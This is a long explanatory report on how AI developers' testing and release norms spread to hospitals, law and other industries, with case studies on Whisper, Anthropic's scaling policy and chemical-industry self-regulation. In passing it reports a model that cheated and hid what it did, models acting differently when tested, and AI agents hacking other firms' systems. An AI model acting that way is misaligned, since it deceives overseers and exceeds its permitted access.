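# How AI developers' norms on safety and speed affect other industries and society

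## How can the habits of a few AI developers affect other industries?

A small number of companies train the AI models that most other organisations rely on. Each company has its own habits in how long it tests a model before release, what it publishes about the tests, how often it releases a new model, and how it responds to faults found later. These habits affect hospitals, banks and software firms, though few of them had any say. Public debate tends to conflate three claims: that a practice spread, that AI developers caused it to spread, and that it made somebody safer or less safe. Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence that a practice spread is by far the easiest to find.

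Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, is a well-documented case. OpenAI put the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) online under a licence that lets anyone build it into a commercial product, but warned in its notes against using it in "high-risk domains". Nabla, a software firm, trained Whisper further on medical language and built a tool that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using the tool (Burke and Schellmann, *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, 2024). Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

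Whisper sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke, mostly during pauses, background noise or music. One transcript included an invented drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics". The computer scientist Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through the model and found wholly invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts. The rate was higher for speakers who pause for longer, such as people with aphasia, a language disorder. Nabla knew of the fault, said it was working on it, and required clinicians to edit and approve each note. But its tool erased the original recording, so nobody could check the note against it afterwards.

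Two years later, Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads for one version of Whisper, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open rival. When Zolkepli tested that Whisper version on 42 recordings of an empty room, it produced words for 61.9% of them.

### The parties, and how many there are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are *frontier developers*, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Nabla is a *downstream developer*, a company that adapts a frontier developer's model or builds a product on it. The hospital is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI product in its own work. Banks and ministries can also be deployers. The people these organisations serve, such as patients or account holders, have usually never heard of the model and have no contract with the company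 that trained it.

An AI developer can sell to hospitals directly and also supply the firms that make their software. In January 2026 OpenAI began selling to hospitals directly, and Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches suite of AI tools for hospitals, health systems* names HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai among the first customers. Abridge and Ambience, which make software for clinical notes, also use OpenAI's models, so a hospital could get those models both from OpenAI and through another firm's software. Banner Health, a group of 33 hospitals, has given more than 55,000 employees a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026).

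The number of AI developers depends on which ones are counted. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. But only 8 developers offered the best performance available at one or more price levels, and the brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic". A developer tends to stay in that group for only a few months. Revenue is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

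OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that it has over 100 million paying customers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's Gemini app has a billion users a month, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because monthly counts run higher than weekly ones.

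Estimates of the share of firms using AI run from a quarter to nine tenths, mostly because they cover different firms and measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of businesses whether they used AI in any function in the past two weeks. For the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% did, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the same survey and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figure with two higher ones. In September, 55.9% of the businesses in the payments company Ramp's transaction data paid for an AI product. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, but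 more than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives more than half of "all businesses" for September, which fits Ramp's data and is double the Census share. The Census figure is the safer one for American business as a whole, but it understates how many people the models reach, because large firms use AI most and employ the most people each.

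### Why a developer's choices can be wrong for everyone else

A *spillover* is an effect of a firm's practice on outside people or firms that the firm neither fully pays for nor is fully paid for. Economists usually call this an "externality". *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes such effects as falling on people "not directly involved in the transactions". The textbook example is smoke from a factory.

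As a hypothetical example, suppose one more month of testing costs a developer $10 million, saves it $4 million in complaints and lawsuits, and prevents $30 million in harm to hospitals and their patients. The extra month has a net benefit of $24 million overall, but the developer loses $6 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances releases the model without it. Early release is the reverse case, because the developer receives the revenue while others bear part of the cost of errors. Both cases fit the general rule in Helbling that markets, left alone, supply too little of what benefits outsiders and too much of what harms them.

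In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. Other economists answered that the parties can sometimes strike a bargain, as when a landlord pays a factory to cut its smoke. It is hard to picture patients striking such a bargain over 7 million medical visits when they do not know which model produced the note. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, adds that firms have less reason to prevent harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it is still uncertain how liability law will treat AI.

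Speed also benefits outsiders. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, and a hospital that could not afford a tool in the first year may be able to buy it in the third. Spillovers are still a reason to expect too little safety work, but they don't show how large the shortfall is or whether a given delay would do more good than harm.

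### Norms of safety and norms of speed

A *norm* is a practice that firms expect of one another and of themselves, whether or not a law requires it. Among frontier developers, the oldest safety norm is probably testing before release. Developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and hire "red teams" to look for ways to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of such testing before the launch of one model, by US and British government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff. The tests matter most when a bad result can stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. TVN24, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model departed from its instructions too often, tended to cheat, and did not always disclose what it was doing.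 Testing is becoming less reliable, though, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two.

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and which safeguards it applies at given levels of capability. *Safeguards* are measures that limit what a model will do or who can use it, such as trained refusals, filters and access checks. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. A *system card* is a document published with a model that describes its capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the known risks. In a *staged release*, the developer gives selected users access to a model before the public, which leaves time to find problems while few people are exposed. A *usage policy* states, as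 part of the contract, what customers may not do with the model.

Developers don't set out their speed norms in published policies of this kind, but they follow them just as regularly. They release often; the number of active text models that the OECD tracks rose from 22 to 453 in a little over two years. They also release products first and fix them later, treating public use as the last round of testing and making updates as complaints come in. This is easy for the developer, but repairing a model in daily use can disrupt the work of deployers who depend on it. The developer of a downloadable model like Whisper can publish a better version but cannot change the copies that people already run. The newest habit is to have AI write most of the developer's own code while people direct and review it.

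### Five routes

Developers' habits spread most visibly through law, when a legislature makes something they already do compulsory for them or for others. For example, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to share certain information about risks. A government order can also affect a developer's users. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

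That episode also shows the second route, the product itself. Organisations that use a model get whatever its developer built into it, good or bad, whether or not they agree with it or know about it. Refusals and filters spread this way, and so did Whisper's invented sentences. Bengio and colleagues call widely used models "single points of failure" because one fault can appear in every application that depends on the same model, whether in finance or health care.

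Contracts and insurance are a third way for developers' habits to spread. A usage policy binds the downstream developer, which may write the same terms into its own agreements with hospitals. Large buyers can also put pressure on developers by asking for test results before they sign, and insurers can do so by charging more for systems without them. The effect of a developer's terms depends largely on whether they are binding. OpenAI's warning about Whisper was only a recommendation, and anyone could download and sell the model.

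Companies in other industries can also copy AI developers' habits without being required to. A bank that has never trained a model can set up a red team for its chatbot because AI companies have red teams and the practice looks sensible. It can adopt weekly releases for the same reason.

Competitive pressure can spread a developer's habits even to firms that don't admire it. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and its rivals face the same choice. Something similar probably holds for companies that build products on these models. If three makers of medical software get access to a new model at the same time, the one that plans a six-month trial has to explain to its investors why the other two are already selling. People in the field speak of a *race to the top* when one firm's higher safety standard leads its rivals to raise theirs,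 and of a *race to the bottom* when a lower standard leads them to lower theirs. Game theorists have also modelled the possibility that downstream firms do less safety work because the developer does more.

In practice the routes overlap. The bank with the red team may have faced pressure from a regulator, a supplier's contract, an insurer and a nervous board, and then it is hard to say which of them led to the red team, or whether the AI developers had any influence.

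### What it takes to show a spillover

To show that an AI developer's practice caused a change elsewhere, a researcher has to establish that the practice came first. The researcher also has to compare the firms or places it reached with those it did not, and rule out other factors that could have caused both the practice and the change.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how one company's research and development affects other companies. Research can help others, because knowledge leaks out, or hurt them, because a better product takes their customers. A correlation between firms' spending and performance can't isolate these effects, because when a field becomes promising, every firm in it spends more and does better, with or without leaks. So they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which altered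 the cost of research for some firms for reasons largely unrelated to how promising their field was. They found that the benefits from leaks outweighed the harm from lost customers, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of society's return to the firm's had grown from 3 to 4. These figures cover research of every kind and can't be used to estimate the value of safety testing at an AI company, but the method can be applied to it.

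Health care gives a small example of what a comparison does. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products for hospitals in January 2026. In the Census survey, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% the following autumn. It is tempting to credit the launches with all 9.5 points. Over the same months, however, the share among all US businesses went from 17.3% to 24.6%, a rise of 7.3 points. Subtract one from the other:

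(27.6 − 18.1) − (24.6 − 17.3) = 2.2 percentage points

This comparison can attribute at most that remainder to anything specific to health care, and even the remainder might be due to sampling error or a change in how hospitals are paid. The comparison group is also poor, because it includes the health care firms themselves and the other industries were getting new models too. Finding anyone the big developers have not reached is a persistent problem in this kind of research.

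A change in a survey's wording can be mistaken for a change in AI use. Reported AI use among the largest American firms rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, but Willison points out that the Census Bureau changed its question between those dates, from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function. Someone looking for the effect of a new model that winter could have wrongly attributed the whole rise to the model.

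Whisper passes some of these tests. The release came first, and anyone can measure the fault because it is in the model itself. Engineers told Burke and Schellmann that they had seen no other transcription tool invent so much, which provides a rough comparison. It is unclear whether Nabla would have built on a more reliable model if OpenAI had held Whisper back. The 1% rate does not show how often patients were harmed, because it comes from a different kind of speech and from Whisper as OpenAI released it, while Nabla used a retrained version and a clinician had to approve its notes. Checking those notes for errors would require comparing them with the recordings, which Nabla's tool had erased.

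## How did one company's safety policy become a legal requirement?

Law is the easiest of the five routes to follow because almost every step leaves a dated document. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Rivals wrote their own, and in January 2026 a California law took effect requiring large developers to have one. Less than two months later, Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its policy.

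### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous organisms. A chess program was at level 1. Level 2 was for models that might give information about making biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model would reach level 3 if it made a catastrophe through misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions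 of dollars in damage.

At each level, Anthropic had to have protections against theft of a model's weights in place before training the model, and protections against misuse before releasing it. Anthropic could sell a level 3 model only after expert red teams had tried and failed to get help from it with causing a catastrophe. If a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

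Anthropic also said that when it judged how much danger a model added, it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison, so a rival's dangerous model could not justify one of its own. It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom."

Anthropic wanted others to copy the policy. In its announcement, it hoped for a race to the top, in which companies would have to solve the safety problems before training bigger models. It also hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". By October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) listed "exportable" among the qualities of good risk governance.

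Anthropic (2026) later set out its full theory of how the policy would work. Staff would hurry to finish safeguards because the company could not launch a model without them. Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could use that as evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. By the time the necessary safeguards became too hard for one company to implement alone, governments would have seen the danger and would help.

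### Twelve companies, twelve versions

OpenAI followed three months later with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which kept the link between test results and limits but replaced the safety levels with grades from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it graded "medium" or below with safeguards on, and would continue developing it only if it graded "high" or below. One of the risk areas was persuasion, which OpenAI moved out of the framework in 2025. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind also adopted a framework within months.

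At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies, and four more joined later. No law required them to do so. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2025. The report lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025 and compares what those policies contain. At least eight of the twenty companies had therefore not published one.

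| Element | Companies, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards at release | 12 | none |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

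The part of the policy that can cost a company money spread the least. All the companies promise safeguards and oversight, but a third of them give no conditions under which they would stop developing a model. METR's counts probably make the weaker documents look stronger than they are, because METR records whether an element is present, not how firm it is. xAI gets credit for thresholds that it says it "may utilize". Cohere's framework mainly concerns malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are real problems but much less severe than the catastrophes Anthropic had in mind.

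Companies kept copying from one another after the first round. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which risks to track.

### What lawmakers took and what they left

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice explains how they can do so. Developers that sign the Code must define measurable tiers for each severe risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their current model hasn't reached. This closely resembles Anthropic's practice of defining the next safety level in advance. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

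Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The requirement to comply lets the state enforce what would otherwise be only a company's statement about itself, though the company still chooses the thresholds. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

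New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar core requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, also requires annual independent audits of large developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most company frameworks had only stated an intention to have outside oversight.

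Lawmakers left out the policy's requirement to pause under set conditions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes that no regulation has come close to requiring such a pause, or specific and ambitious safeguards. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the revision of Anthropic's. In his experience, officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so it is much easier to require a practice that developers already follow than one that none of them follows.

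### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and published a frank assessment of the old one. The company counted the old policy's effect on its own conduct as a success. To meet the level 3 standard, it had built classifiers, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs for material on chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky describes this as work that involved many departments. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products, others dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and firms that resell the model had to run the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have got this far without something like the policy, though he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort.

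Anthropic also claimed that its safety policy had influenced rivals and lawmakers, citing the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic's plan to use thresholds to build agreement about risk mostly failed. The company had imagined that a model would visibly cross a threshold and everyone would then see the danger. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that developers release more powerful models before the results are in, so the industry's norm of frequent release was undermining the evidence its safety norm depended on.

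Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Meanwhile, the policy's next levels, which implied protecting model weights against the best-resourced state attackers, were getting closer. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its highest security standard "currently not possible".

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the implied promise to pause. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy required at the next level, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards. It added a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a "Risk Report" every three to six months, which also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra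 risk. It has since revised the policy four times, to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage from version 3.0 of the company's policy. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

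Karnofsky's other argument, about honesty, is harder to dismiss as self-serving. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years. Everyone who assessed a model knew this, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not crossed. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but a test is less reliable when one possible result would badly damage the company running it.

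Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the AI policy research group GovAI, at first disliked the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that a broken promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a report that finds the risk unacceptable and justifies release anyway will not cause the same alarm. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding any transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They also write that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

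They still came to a partly favourable view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise that the company would drop when it became hard to keep. They also liked the reports on internal models, which no other frontier developer produced in a structured way, and a new pledge to match a rival's safeguards where these work better and cost about the same. Their conclusion seems right about the text of the policy, but it is less reassuring about the nearly two and a half years before the change, when many people thought the promise was binding. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

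### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

METR had recommended allowing this kind of retreat years before Anthropic's in 2026. Its first description of these policies, in 2023, proposed an escape clause for a company whose rivals rushed ahead, provided the company admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, was much broader and applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle.

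OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, which lets it lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These terms are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 terms, which could apply when a rival was only close to a threshold.

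Both clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds when other dangerous models already exist. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1% with no capable model on the market, 3% with one unprotected model and 3.1% with two. Under the rule Anthropic used in 2023, which ignored rivals' models, the second model adds 2 percentage points, the increase it would cause by itself. Its marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points. The second developer's calculation is correct, but a third and a fourth can make the same one, and together they attribute almost all of the danger to the first developer.

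This makes Anthropic's original race-to-the-top claim hard to accept. Its rivals copied the framework, and some companies have added classifiers against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. But the escape clauses got wider over the same years, and a race to the top should have narrowed them. That isn't enough to show a race to the bottom, since METR had recommended such clauses from the beginning and nothing shows that OpenAI took its clause from Anthropic.

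Karnofsky rejects the charge that version 3.0 started one. He doubts that any frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, and thinks that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal. He also denies that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would gain from restraint if they could trust each other. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause simply as a chance to overtake.

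### After the retreat

OpenAI's next published step was a Frontier Governance Framework, issued in May 2026 to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. This step matches neither what Williams and Freund feared nor what they hoped for.

The largest joint step came on 29 September 2026, when the heads or senior leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of control in the one-page text. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and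 chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. It is also to assign an internal team to check that these controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

Much of this already appeared in the frameworks. The provision for an outside auditor is firmer than what most of them offered, and the Accord adds an explicit control on hacking, seven months after Anthropic removed references to cyber operations in version 3.0. But the four layers drop the if-then structure, since they include no capability thresholds and no condition for stopping. The Accord also doesn't address the speed of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

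Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Its steps might one day become law, according to the Accord's own text. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility". With one state law in force and two more on the way, the federal government chose another voluntary promise, so the norm has not moved steadily from promise to law. It is still unclear whether voluntary programmes of this kind make an industry safer.

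### Would the laws have come anyway?

Anthropic's policy came before the laws and closely resembles them. This doesn't prove that the policy led to the laws, because both may have come from the same people and concerns. Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the idea. It also wrote in 2023 that its commitments followed the spirit of policy proposals emerging in Britain, the EU and the US, and that its level 2 measures overlapped substantially with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House that July. The British government was also interested in such policies, and Anthropic described its safety levels again in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which was part of its reply to that government.

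In December 2023, OpenAI thanked other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, but it linked to METR's general description of the idea, dated a week after Anthropic's policy, rather than to the policy itself. This also suggests that OpenAI could have learned of the idea from METR even if Anthropic had published nothing that September.

The drafters of the EU Code and the state laws all worked after several companies had published frameworks, so there is no good example of what lawmakers would have written without them. Lawmakers would probably still have demanded some document about severe risks, since governments were already asking developers for safety commitments before Anthropic published its framework. The form of the document is easier to trace. The idea of a published framework in which a company ties its safeguards to its own capability thresholds comes from METR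 and Anthropic, and Anthropic showed that a leading developer could adopt one and stay in business. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind such voluntary standards "helped to inform" early policy, and the evidence supports about that much.

The argument for lawmakers borrowing from companies is that in 2023 hardly anyone outside the developers knew which safeguards were workable. Because of Anthropic's experience with level 3, legislators could draw on measures that a company had run at what it called reasonable cost, rather than on guesses. Karnofsky had hoped that such practices would serve as a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong, and thought that they might be the best available if it was weak.

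One problem with basing laws on company policies is that companies decide which practices lawmakers can borrow. If lawmakers mostly require what developers already do, a safeguard that every developer finds too expensive never becomes law, however much it would benefit people outside the companies. Those outside benefits are what give the state a reason to step in. The omission of the pause fits this pattern, although Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline show that legislators sometimes ask for more. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early advocate of the policies, warmly supports them but denies that voluntary adoption could replace regulation.

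A law like SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. It holds a company to what it publishes in its framework, so promising more brings more legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep one document for the legal requirements and a separate policy for their larger ambitions. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If regulators enforce only the compliance document, a developer can legally weaken the broader policy whenever competition makes it uncomfortable to follow.

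## When have voluntary programmes made an industry safer?

A *voluntary programme* is a set of safety rules that firms in an industry adopt together without being legally required to. The White House Accord is new, but other industries have run such programmes for decades. In the chemical industry, economists have compared firms that joined with firms that didn't, and their findings are mostly discouraging. The nuclear power industry's programme has the best reputation, but its effect is the hardest to measure.

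### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, its main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian firms had started, and made it a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as emergency planning and pollution.

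The codes told companies what to do but set no pollution targets. A member had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress and sent the result to the association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never used its power to expel a member.

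King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories have had to file since 1987. Their data ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. The programme had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

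Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, so the fall alone does not show that the programme worked. In the simpler of King and Lenox's two models, members improved more slowly. In the stricter model, which looks for changes when a firm joins or leaves, the difference was no longer significant, though few firms joined or left. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster while members continued at their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members most, by drawing critics' attention to them.

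They also found that firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join. Suppose that membership costs $0.5 million a year in paperwork, and that the badge is worth $1 million to a clean firm and $5 million to a dirty one, which faces more lawsuits and protests. If nobody inspects, both firms join, and the dirty one gains nine times as much. Economists call this *adverse selection*. If the dirty firm would have to spend $10 million to pass an inspection, it stays out, and outsiders can start to use the badge to tell clean firms from dirty ones. A related problem, *moral hazard*, arises after joining, because the badge's protection gives a firm less reason to clean up.

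Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Lenox and Jennifer Nash found some further support for the selection explanation in 2003, when they compared four trade-association programmes across more than 4,000 firms. Cleaner firms tended to join at least one of them. Lenox and Nash suspected that expulsion explained the difference, because the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members.

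A firm's reasons for joining a voluntary programme can distort comparisons between members and non-members. If firms with the worst problems join to get help, members will look bad however useful the programme is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for factors that push a firm to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. In an earlier draft, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make it worthwhile for Dow to join, and the programme would then also cover its plant in Louisiana, where nobody had applied any pressure.

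One study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of the average decline. The method assumes that Dow's engineers in New Jersey, for example, don't share what they learn with its plants in Louisiana, which is a strong assumption. The 15.9% estimate is therefore less reliable than the finding of no benefit, which two quite different studies support.

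The programme does, however, appear to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied it over the same years and found that it prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year, which is still a reduction but a much smaller one.

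The most likely reason for the split is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while emissions from its chimneys mostly harm other people. A programme that only spreads good practice can help firms do what is already in their interest, but it seems to do little about harm to other people, which is the reason for wanting a programme.

### Outside certification and ISO 14001

The obvious remedy was to send in inspectors. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to King and Lenox that a "modernized management system" had already replaced the old codes. From 2005, every member also needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

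*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. This may be because auditors certify that a company has a system for managing pollution, not that it pollutes less.

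ISO 14001, an international standard that works in much the same way, has a better record. To be certified, a site needs an environmental management system approved by an outside auditor, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution. They found that certified sites cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for the sites' past records and the fact that sites chose whether to join.

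This is hard to reconcile with the results for Responsible Care. One difference is that a company can choose which sites to certify under ISO 14001, whereas Responsible Care normally covers the whole firm. Companies may pick sites that were about to improve anyway, and statistical corrections don't always account for that.

Large buyers did a lot to spread ISO 14001. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified within a few years. Prakash and Potoski later examined 108 countries and found that firms adopted the standard more readily where firms in their country's main export markets had already adopted it. This is good evidence that customers can spread a practice down a supply chain and across borders. It doesn't show whether suppliers who got certified to keep Ford's business went on to pollute less.

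### How nuclear plants police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident at any one utility could put the whole industry out of business.

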